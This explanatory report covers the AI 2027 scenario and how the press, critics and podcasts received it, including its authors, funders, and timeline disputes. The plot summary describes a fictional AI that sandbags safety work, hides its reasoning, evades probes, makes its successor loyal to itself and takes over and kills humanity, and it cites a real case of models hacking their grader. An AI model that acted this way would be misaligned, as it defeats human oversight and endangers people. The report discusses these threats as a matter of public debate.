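# How the press, politicians and the public have responded to AI 2027 and similar warnings, and how advocacy groups present them

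## AI 2027, its authors and the groups that publicise such scenarios

AI 2027 is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence. Five authors published it online on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit. It runs month by month from mid-2025 and follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over AI research. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the AI kills humanity in 2030 and one in which a small group of Americans keeps control of it. Reporters, podcast hosts, politicians and video makers discussed it over the following months, and it became the best known of several recent attempts to warn a general audience that AI could lead to catastrophe. The authors call it a scenario, meaning a detailed account of one possible future, not necessarily the one they think most likely.

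*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) centres on the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It describes a system that would outdo Einstein at physics and Bismarck at politics. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

### The story

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025, when companies sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. These agents can do mundane jobs such as ordering a burrito, but they often bungle them. Coding agents do better. OpenBrain, a company invented to avoid singling out a real one, builds the world's largest datacentres and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, since whoever automates that work first can outpace its competitors. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress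 50% faster.

AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. The authors estimate that only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole advance about five times faster. Each model helps to build the next, and the multiplier rises from 3 in January 2027 to 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

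In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power in mid-2026, and its leaders begin to bring the country's best researchers together around a company called DeepCent. China is still behind, so in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. They copy its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) from 25 servers in small pieces, in under two hours. After that, the United States leads by only months, and whenever someone proposes slowing down, others answer that China would win.

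In the scenario, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. It is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human speed. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. AI 2027 explains how this could happen without anyone wanting it. OpenBrain trains the model mostly to succeed at hard tasks, and can check its honesty only where someone can verify the answer. Everywhere else, a claim that merely looks true earns the same score as a true one. Agent-4 therefore likes succeeding at tasks and regards the rules much as a chief executive might regard red tape. As a real and much milder example, AI 2027 cites a training run at OpenAI in which models cheated the program that graded them. Researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning.

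In AI 2027, nobody can read Agent-4's reasoning as English text. OpenBrain's newer models reason in long lists of numbers, which the scenario calls "neuralese", because this is faster and carries more information than English.

OpenBrain has Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5, and Agent-4 sets about making the new model loyal to Agent-4. Monitoring finds that copies of Agent-4 with random noise added get better at some safety-research tasks, which suggests the unaltered model had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging deception and takeover, but neither finding is conclusive. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and Congress issues subpoenas. With DeepCent two months behind, a joint committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 in favour in one ending and 6–4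 against in the other.

In the "race" ending it votes to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-5 then wins over the government, largely by giving excellent advice, supplying the evidence of safety that officials hope to see, and setting off an economic boom. China's AI does much the same in Beijing. Both countries build robot factories and weapons, then agree in 2029 to replace their AIs with a shared one, under a peace deal that the AIs have arranged for their own benefit. In mid-2030 the shared AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and most people die within hours.

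This ending is an existential catastrophe. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, and here both happen. AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance of human control at December 2027, about two and a half years before the killing.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts the model down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can check, but it is less capable, with a multiplier of 20 against Agent-4's 70. The President therefore gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its American rivals to protect the lead. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence that does what it is told. China's superintelligence is misaligned but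 weaker, and accepts a share of outer space. Diseases and poverty recede, and people start to colonise the solar system.

This ending is happier but hardly democratic, since ten to twenty executives and officials control the AI. Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, called such an arrangement "technofeudalism" in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

### The authors and what they wanted

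Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author and runs the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who then ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer to rewrite the team's material in an engaging style, and takes no credit for the forecast.

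People who introduce Kokotajlo tend to mention a forecast and a resignation. He posted the forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was correct, and continued this way to 2026. He thought reality would diverge from the forecast quickly, but it stayed closer than he expected. He foresaw popular chatbots, models that write out their reasoning before they answer, American limits on chip exports to China, and training runs costing $100 million or more.

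Kokotajlo also got some things wrong. The export limits came in 2022, two years earlier than in his story. The widespread AI propaganda that fills much of his later chapters mostly did not appear, and the internet did not break up into separate ideological territories. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him year by year and found the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo conceded that he had been wrong about propaganda and said that his predictions about chip factories had been too vague to grade properly. The record is impressive for an essay written in 2021, but it is a single forecast, and being right about chatbots is only modest evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the part of AI 2027 up to the end of 2026 substantially better grounded than the rest.

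Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after two years as a governance researcher. He gives his reason on the AI Futures Project's blog as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do whatever a skilled person can. He refused to sign a clause that would have barred him from disparaging the company. The profile *Daniel Kokotajlo*, from TIME's 2024 list of influential people in AI, put the equity he risked by refusing at about $2 million.

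After the first press reports about such clauses, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never enforced them and that he had not known of the provision, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), nevertheless raised the clauses in a letter to him. Kokotajlo also signed a public letter with other current and former employees of AI companies, asking for a "right to warn" the public without reprisal. All this made it hard to accuse him of advertising the industry's products, a common complaint about people who warn of AI catastrophe.

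Kokotajlo and colleagues say their "goal is predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In AI 2027's *Footnotes*, they say they hope it does not come true. They wrote it one period at a time from the present day, and discarded it and started again many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people. The year in the title was their most likely date for AGI, but their medians (the year by which each thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived) ranged from 2028 to 2035.

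The two endings of AI 2027 do not have equal standing. The authors wrote the race ending first, by asking at each step what would happen next. They then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely route from the same crisis to continued human control, and found it harder to write. In an appendix, they warn that the slowdown ending is not a roadmap, although they think slowing down is a better choice than racing.

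So "no recommendation" means that they were not proposing the steps in the story. They still hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures, and planned prizes for the best rival scenarios. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander, speaking for himself, hoped that researchers considering letting AI systems think in neuralese would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story. The group published its actual advice in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it called for an international deal on a "verified slowdown".

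How presenters frame AI 2027, through what they stress, leave out and compare it to, affects how audiences understand it. One presenter could describe only the scenario's bioweapons in 2030, while another could open with the authors' remark that they depict "one of many possible futures". Both would be quoting accurately, but the first audience would take the scenario as a prediction and the second as a thought experiment.

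### The organisations

Organised public warnings about AI predate AI 2027. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories, in an open letter, to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but the leading laboratories carried on. In a one-sentence statement that May, the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Neither text described step by step how a catastrophe would happen, which AI 2027 attempted to do.

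Five organisations have repeatedly been involved in spreading such warnings. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good and now prioritises AI. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation was also a major early funder of the Center for AI Safety, which does research, supports other researchers and has a sister organisation that lobbies for legislation.

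The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from technology, especially AI. Its funding comes largely from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its first two decades on the theory of safe AI. It lost hope that the research would be ready in time and now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Open Philanthropy and individual donors, including Buterin, have funded MIRI. ControlAI, a newer group based in London, urges legislators to ban superintelligence and relies on private donations.

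The AI Futures Project is primarily a research group. It says its main funders are one large individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute. On its Manifund fundraising page, *AI Futures Project*, the group describes its outreach as answering requests from influential policymakers and media outlets.

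These groups share some donors, and several pay for online videos, but they want different things. 80,000 Hours wants its audience to change jobs, ControlAI wants people to write to their representatives, and MIRI wants governments to stop the leading AI companies from trying to build superintelligence.

They also disagree about whether public opinion can matter in time, and AI 2027 gives campaigners little reason to think it can. Public anger after the leak helps tip the committee towards the slowdown, but the same anger precedes the race ending and has no effect there. Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten that if AI moves this fast, there will be no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation, and the outcome will depend on a few people inside the companies. He also opposed campaigns that urge safety-minded employees to quit. The groups that lobby for new laws are betting either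 that he is wrong or that AI will take longer to arrive than in the story.

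## How newspapers and expert critics received AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, though it is unclear how many of them finished the text, which is very long. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Journalists mostly wrote about the story and its lead author. The most thorough criticism came from bloggers and forum users, several of whom worked through the calculations in the scenario's research supplements.

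### The press

The *New York Times* covered AI 2027 in the week it came out. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland at their Berkeley office. His article also ran in Malaysia, as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Roose opened with events from the scenario, in which Chinese spies steal American AI secrets and engineers discover that their models deceive them. He called the scenario "a piece of rigorously researched science fiction".

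Kokotajlo used a whiteboard to take Roose through the forecast's four milestones. In the forecast, AI becomes a superhuman coder in early 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027. In late 2027 or early 2028 it becomes a superintelligent AI researcher, far better than any human at improving AI, and general superintelligence follows soon after.

Roose signalled doubts about AI 2027. He quoted Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who had reviewed the forecast and said it did not "seem to be grounded in scientific evidence". Roose called some of the group's views extreme, citing Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He also mentioned Kokotajlo and Lifland's ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have warned about AI for years. Roose expected powerful AI soon,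 but was not convinced that a superhuman coder would automatically pick up the other skills it needed, or that progress would be smooth. He still thought such forecasts were worth writing. Farhadi was the only outside expert he quoted, and Farhadi's remark is too general to test because it does not identify a specific error in the forecast.

Roose's article also omitted the committee's vote and the two endings, because his summary stopped in late 2027, with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue. He wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence within two to three years, without mentioning that their medians ran as late as 2035. That simplification came partly from Kokotajlo, who told Roose that "we predict" AIs better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so".

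Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, was annoyed by coverage of this kind. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives only his own views, he accused people of "burying the lede", which he took to be the strong chance that everyone would be effectively dead in six years. A July 2025 column in Cityview, a Des Moines paper, made the opposite mistake. Its headline, *We will all be dead by 2030, credentialed forecast on artificial intelligence predicts*, presented the scenario's race ending as the forecast.

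Several outlets set AI 2027 beside a more sceptical view. The *New York Times* ran "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" on 15 May 2025 and "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon" the next day. The UCSF NeuroAI Lab posted the two articles together in *Radically unpredictable times* (2025). AI 2027 was usually contrasted with *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The columnist Ezra Klein was among those who paired the two, according to Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

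Ethan Zuckerman made the comparison in *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), a column for the British magazine Prospect. He explained that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to transform most fields, because hospitals and roads are full of unusual cases that AI systems handle badly. His example was radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said nine years earlier that people should stop training radiologists. Since then, the Mayo Clinic has adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and increased its number of radiologists by 55%. Zuckerman sympathised with Narayanan and Kapoor's view but disliked the word "normal", because programmers have never before had to coax and restrain machines they do not understand. He also misdated AI 2027's bioweapon attack, putting it in "the mid-2030s"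 instead of mid-2030.

Newspapers made the two camps look further apart than they were by pairing *AI 2027* with *AI as Normal Technology*. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists many points on which they agree about the near term. Both camps think AI will behave mostly like an ordinary tool until strong AGI arrives, if it does, and that a high benchmark score does not mean a system can do the corresponding job. They disagree mainly about whether AI research will become self-accelerating, which readers of the newspaper coverage could easily miss.

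Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* essay *Two Paths for A.I.* opened with Kokotajlo's resignation and described him as "affable, informed, and anxious". The Week's digest of press opinion, *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thought humanity had many years, if not decades, to prepare. The digest contrasted his view with that of Steven Levy of *Wired*, who allowed that the fears might be overblown but pointed out that the heads of nearly all the big AI companies expect superintelligence soon and admit that controlling it is a work in progress.

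### Bottlenecks

Steve Newman, a software engineer, challenged the arithmetic in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He began with the supplements' own median estimates of how long humans would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or extra computing power: 3.4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, another 19 to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 to superintelligence.

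AI 2027 then estimates how much AI would speed up the work: 5 times once there is a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman researcher and 250 times with a superintelligent researcher. Dividing the time each stage would otherwise take by the speed-up at its start gives about 8, 9 and 5 months. Because the speed-up also grows during each stage, the estimated total is about a year, for work that would otherwise take more than a century.

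Amdahl's Law, a rule from computer engineering, limits speed-ups of this kind. Suppose a new model takes 100 days of work, and AI does 90 days' worth a thousand times faster but cannot help with the other 10. The job still takes a little over 10 days, so it goes only about 10 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which never exceeds 1 / (1 − *p*). For a speed-up of 250, the part that AI cannot help with has to take under 10 hours of the 100 days. For the speed-up of 2,000 that AI 2027 gives for superintelligence itself, that part has to take under 72 minutes.

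Newman doubted that AI research was nearly that uniform. Companies also collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and evaluate safety, and he expected some of these activities to resist automation. The AI 2027 supplements had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that AI could make up for carrying out experiments slowly by choosing much better ones. Newman thought this worked only if progress were the product of two factors, whereas it depends on many.

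Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argued that a superhuman AI researcher can, by definition, do everything the best human researcher can, including the tasks that are hardest for AI, about 30 times faster. If AI cannot improve on human quality for one day's worth of a 100-day job, it still finishes that part in 48 minutes. This raises the maximum speed-up for the whole job from 100 times to 3,000 times.

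Newman accepted the point in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He explained that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone who does what people with that job title do, and he withdrew the part of his objection that relied on that reading. But an AI that must match the best humans at every part of the job is much harder to build, and companies have to build the first one without its help. Newman said he might therefore lengthen his estimate for the early milestones. He still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, but allowed that his intuition could be wrong. Greenblatt thought the multipliers in AI 2027 were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance expected a slower takeoff than AI 2027 does.

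Greenblatt's definition does not address the limits on computing power. Even the best researchers need chips to run experiments, which often take days or weeks. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* made this argument using the scenario's own figures. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder and has about 5 million high-end chips for experiments, or 25 chips per coder. The reviewer would prefer a sixth as many coders and another million chips, and estimated the speed-up from superhuman coders at between 1.2 and 3 times, compared with AI 2027's estimate of 5.

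The supplements answer that such coders would waste less computing power by catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early. The reviewer asked why, if those savings were so large, the companies had not already hired people to make them. Greenblatt thought better judgement about which experiments to run might be worth far more. He reasoned that the best researchers probably get 10 times as much out of the same chips as the median employee of an AI company, so an AI that surpassed the best researchers by an even wider margin might get 100 times as much, though he called this a naive extrapolation. The dispute depends on this assumption, and neither side had much data on it.

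### A story without accidents

Harms admired AI 2027 and agreed with most of it, but called its storyline "unrealistically smooth". AI 2027 builds its story one plausible step at a time. People who plan construction projects this way routinely finish late, he argued, because something always goes wrong. A war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack, steep tariffs on chips or the exposure of a chief executive as a criminal would each be unlikely in any given month, but together they make delay likely. A lucky breakthrough cannot speed things up as much as a catastrophe can slow them down.

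Harms thought the scenario in AI 2027 was the most likely single story but still too fast. In the most likely version of events, humans lost control around the end of 2027, but the median date was around 2030 or 2031. He predicted that people would look back and conclude that AI 2027 had been wrong about the pace, and he wished it had put this warning somewhere more visible than a footnote.

The authors agree about the median. They made the same argument when a reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the crucial developments until the next decade. If a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30% chance, a writer who always chooses the likelier branch will leave out all three. But if the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one probably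 happens.

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected smaller shocks to matter less. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that American tariffs could make a cutting-edge data centre 15–17% more expensive. Kokotajlo's group answered that the computing power behind the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which six weeks of growth makes up for a 17% rise in cost. They allowed for a delay of a few months.

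This is a good defence of the method, but it does not help people who see only the title and the dates, because nobody has told them to allow for accidents.

Harms also expected several American companies to stay within a couple of months of each other, whereas AI 2027 has OpenBrain well ahead, and he was not convinced that China would fall behind. The authors replied that most industries have a leader and that, once AI is improving itself, a lead of even a few months becomes a large gap in capability. Harms thought only the race ending was realistic, and wrote that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

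Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why Agent-4 let OpenBrain lock its shared memory when it should have known that the company had caught it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, or that the committee might make the decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it, but he was also willing to count the point against the slowdown ending.

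Some readers who took the danger seriously doubted the later chapters for other reasons. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin questioned the assumption that the leading AI would rapidly gain "godlike" economic and destructive powers. Inference Magazine's reviewer thought the scenario's politicians were implausible. In the race ending, the committee is "jubilant" at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. The reviewer argued that real governments would be terrified that one side might escape deterrence, because the other would have every reason to act first.

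### Backlash

In AI 2027, the public turns against AI but accomplishes little. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought resistance would accomplish much more and would grow with the speed of progress. He called AI progress "homeostatic", like a body that sweats when it overheats (*Homeostatic AI Progress*). A company that wins hundreds of millions of customers has to hire lawyers, marketers and managers, and tends to lose its talent for research. Chips that serve those customers cannot also train the next model. Factories and power stations take years to build, so decisions already made largely determine how many chips there will be in 2027.

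Leicht also expected people who lost their trades to AI to demand a halt. He compared the mechanisation of weaving, which came suddenly and provoked violent uprisings, with that of farming, which was slow enough for people to move to cities and find other work. He thought an American administration that had promised jobs would agree to a halt, and that if it did not, its opponents would promise one.

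Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that these effects are real, but said that in their scenario most of the development happens in private, before the public has much to react to. Leicht had predicted this reply. He argued that companies would soon need sums equal to a sizeable part of a large country's GDP, and that nobody would invest that much without seeing the product at work in the economy. Harms also expected companies to keep releasing their best models to attract investors and staff. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had never made a product, had a valuation of $30 billion. They said private demonstrations would keep investors paying for the single year needed.

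That answer depends on the process taking only a year. If Newman's bottlenecks or a shortage of chips stretch it to four or five years, a company cannot sustain itself on private demonstrations, and Leicht's frictions have time to take effect. The authors also stood by a forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling. They said that the most alarming systems would be secret and that answers to the poll question are hard to shift, since only 1% had named climate change the month before. In the story, the figure for AI reaches 20% only in October 2027, the month of the leak.

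### A model that hardly depends on its starting data

A critic found something closer to a plain mistake in the supplements' estimate of when the first superhuman coder will arrive. When Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, experimented with the code, one of its two models gave nearly the same answer whatever he entered for the abilities of present-day AI.

That model extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks and works out how long a task can be before AI fails too often. The authors began with a "time horizon" of 15 minutes, meaning AI succeeded at 80% of tasks that take a person that long, and assumed the horizon would at first double in 4.5 months. They gave 40–45% of the weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational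 physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal, sets out what follows from these assumptions.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Even an endless series of such doublings takes only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or any other length. Johnson tried an absurd starting point of 15 nanoseconds. The curve then needs almost 36 doublings, or 44 months, to reach 15 minutes, and goes from there to infinity in the remaining month. He said that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become AGI within a few years. The full simulation also varies its inputs and lets AI speed up the research, but with the 15-nanosecond start, its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and its median was 2035.

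Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that they had implemented the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made clearer how heavily it influenced the result. They denied that this invalidated the forecast, saying they had relied more on their other model, which estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks and how much harder real work is. They also argued that nobody would expect a sloth's progress to accelerate like that.

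AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* developed the last point in December 2025. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, then a much weaker AI should start with much slower doublings, and Johnson had lowered the starting ability without slowing them. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but the result still depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, rather than 10%, the 45 months would become 90. As titotal pointed out, the original version gave the 10% no margin of uncertainty.

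The authors paid Johnson and titotal $500 each under a scheme that rewarded people for finding errors. Correcting those errors and a few smaller ones moved this model's median date for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which is a large drop, though 30% would still be alarming. The authors did not retreat on the shape of the curve. They said they should have given accelerating growth more weight, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon.

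titotal and Lifland still disagreed on the more basic question of when to rely on a model. titotal, a physicist, wanted a model to have strong theoretical reasons or a good fit with past data before anyone based life decisions on it, saw neither in this one, and declined to offer a rival forecast. Lifland answered that people have to guess anyway, and that a flawed model is better than none. Someone who starts law school, he argued, is betting that AGI will not arrive in time to make the degree worthless, even if they never put a number on it.

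### Forecast or advocacy

The authors call AI 2027 a forecast. They have compared it to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare without predicting how the war would go. Lifland told Roose, "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging." Inference Magazine's reviewer recommended reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win readers over to its authors' outlook.

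One supporter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, praised AI 2027 as an "advocacy document" and wished more researchers would publish this way. Readers click a red button for the bad ending or a green one for the good ending, and the research is on separate pages for those who want it. In the commenter's view, the good ending has enough practical detail for a White House official to imagine following it.

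SE Gyges, a much less friendly critic on the same forum, argued that readers generally take AI 2027 as a recommendation, whatever the authors intended, and that it recommends the wrong thing. Most of the plot concerns an arms race with a Chinese company. Only the American AI turns out aligned, and the government gives OpenBrain the resources of its American rivals. Gyges read this as a variation on OpenAI's business plan. The charge is a version of the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe are a sales pitch, because they make AI companies' products seem powerful. Defenders pointed to the authors' statement that they hoped none of it would happen, and to the equity that Kokotajlo had been willing to lose.

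Gyges's claim about readers can be tested, but Gyges offered little evidence for it. The main example was an interview with Vice President JD Vance, who worried that China would not pause if America did. Press coverage does not support the claim. Zuckerman and Marcus both read AI 2027 as a warning about misalignment, though Marcus disliked it. Roose described the rivalry with China as part of a prediction. None of the three urged America to race.

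The commenter who praised AI 2027 as advocacy has the better case, because it is about the text rather than its audience. "Forecast" reasonably describes the story up to the committee's vote and the race ending. But the authors began the slowdown ending from the outcome they were looking for. It works as an argument for slowing down when it is presented behind a green button beside the race ending, regardless of any footnote.

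### The bets

Forecasters can show confidence in their predictions by risking money on them. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet against AI 2027, and many offered to. Most of the proposed bets depended on whether AI would begin to improve itself explosively in 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not want to make the same bet repeatedly, so they asked for conditional bets about what would follow if such an explosion took place.

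Diego Basch made one of the first two bets that AI 2027's authors confirmed. He wagered $100, at even odds, that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with the software executive Guillermo Rauch as judge. Even odds were bold for the authors, because the supplements give three overall medians for that milestone, 2028, 2030 and 2033, and only someone who believed the earliest would expect to profit from their side of the bet.

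Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet the AI 2027 team that their scenario would prove less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. If AI 2027 has done at least as well by April 2028, Kulveit pays $800. If not, he receives $100. The judges will come from a list that includes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AIs at the time. The team can expect to profit only if AI 2027 has better than a one-in-nine chance of matching or beating the older forecast. Whoever wrote the team's announcement thought even those odds were too optimistic, and joked that they were "basically giving money away to Jan".

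## How podcast hosts presented AI 2027 to their audiences

Podcasts gave Kokotajlo and his colleagues much more time to discuss AI 2027 than newspapers, which printed only a few quotations from them. They joked that they had received invitations from "something like a million podcasts". They published a viewing figure for only one appearance, Dwarkesh Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a three-hour interview that came out with the scenario. It had 166,000 viewers in its first few weeks. Glasp, a website that stores transcripts of online videos, later showed 333,200 YouTube views for it.

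Kokotajlo said much the same things on every show, but the hosts asked him very different questions. Patel's technical audience heard a long argument about what limits the speed of research. Listeners to conservative talk radio heard that nobody could be trusted with superintelligence, but they heard very little about the scenario itself.

### Introducing the guest

Most hosts introduced Kokotajlo through his break with OpenAI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer titled his episode *OpenAI whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo on superintelligence and existential risk of AI*. In *Former OpenAI Researcher WARNS of "Reckless Race" for AI Control*, Glenn Beck told his conservative radio audience that Kokotajlo had "walked away from millions of equity". Patel said, more accurately, that he had risked it. OpenAI later dropped the policy that put the equity at risk, and Kokotajlo kept it, as he told Luisa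 Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast later in 2025. He did not know this would happen when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere.

Hosts also relied on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. On Patel's show, Scott Alexander told listeners to stop the podcast and read it, because Kokotajlo "got it almost exactly right". Kokotajlo thought Alexander was overselling it. In *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama*, an episode of the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork*, Roose and Newton (2025) gave the 2021 forecast as the main reason to take AI 2027 seriously. Roose had written the newspaper's article on AI 2027 the week before. The hosts told listeners that AI 2027 "is science fiction", but they also called it a rigorous and methodical attempt to sketch the future. One of them bet that a good number of its events would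 have come true by 2027.

*Lawfare*, which covers law and national security, described AI 2027 the most cautiously. In the notes for its episode *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), it said that the report explored the "hypothetical evolution of AI".

### The herald of the apocalypse

Ross Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) gave AI 2027 its most religious treatment. Douthat is a conservative Catholic columnist at the *New York Times*, which ran the edited transcript on 15 May 2025 as the "Total A.I. Domination" article. He interviewed Vice President JD Vance for the same podcast, *Interesting Times*, later that month.

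The transcript begins with several questions, including "When will Skynet be fully operational?" Skynet is the military AI that starts a nuclear war against humanity in the *Terminator* films. Douthat then asks whether people will merge with "some kind of machine god" or be killed by their own creation, and welcomes Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse". Kokotajlo replies, "Thanks for that introduction, I suppose".

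In the podcast's introduction, which differs from the printed one, Douthat says the future might be a "post-work pleasure dome" run by oligarchs, or everyone might be dead. He then says he is "personally skeptical" that the danger is so immediate and suspects AI has more limits than the scenario allows. The printed introduction mentions Skynet but leaves out these doubts, so readers saw the prediction before they learned that he was sceptical of it.

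A few minutes into the interview, Douthat asked about the first stage of the forecast, in which AI takes over computer programming. Before answering, Kokotajlo said that the future was very hard to predict, that AI 2027 was "just one particular scenario", and that he was now guessing "more like 2028 instead of 2027, actually". Douthat replied that an extra year of human civilisation was "very exciting".

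That disclaimer was early and clear, but it covered only Kokotajlo's own guess. He did not mention that some of his co-authors expected AGI years later than he did. He said things could go faster or slower, but the only number he gave was a one-year correction, which could easily leave a listener thinking he knew the date almost exactly.

Jobs, wealth and robots took up about 11 minutes of the hour. Douthat accepted that AI might make society richer while putting people out of work, and asked what those people would do all day. Kokotajlo expected them to protest, and expected companies and governments to buy them off with handouts.

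Douthat then raised his main doubt, which came from years of writing about American politics. Even if a superintelligence worked out how to build a robot plumber, he said, someone would still have to find land for the factory, get planning permission and arrange supplies, all of which people control. He guessed that mass production would take another five to ten years. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to happen much faster. In the scenario, governments create special economic zones with no red tape, because the AIs promise enormous wealth and China is doing the same. Kokotajlo asked Douthat to imagine a president whose superintelligent advisers say they can transform the economy in one year if he cuts the red tape, or in ten if he does not.

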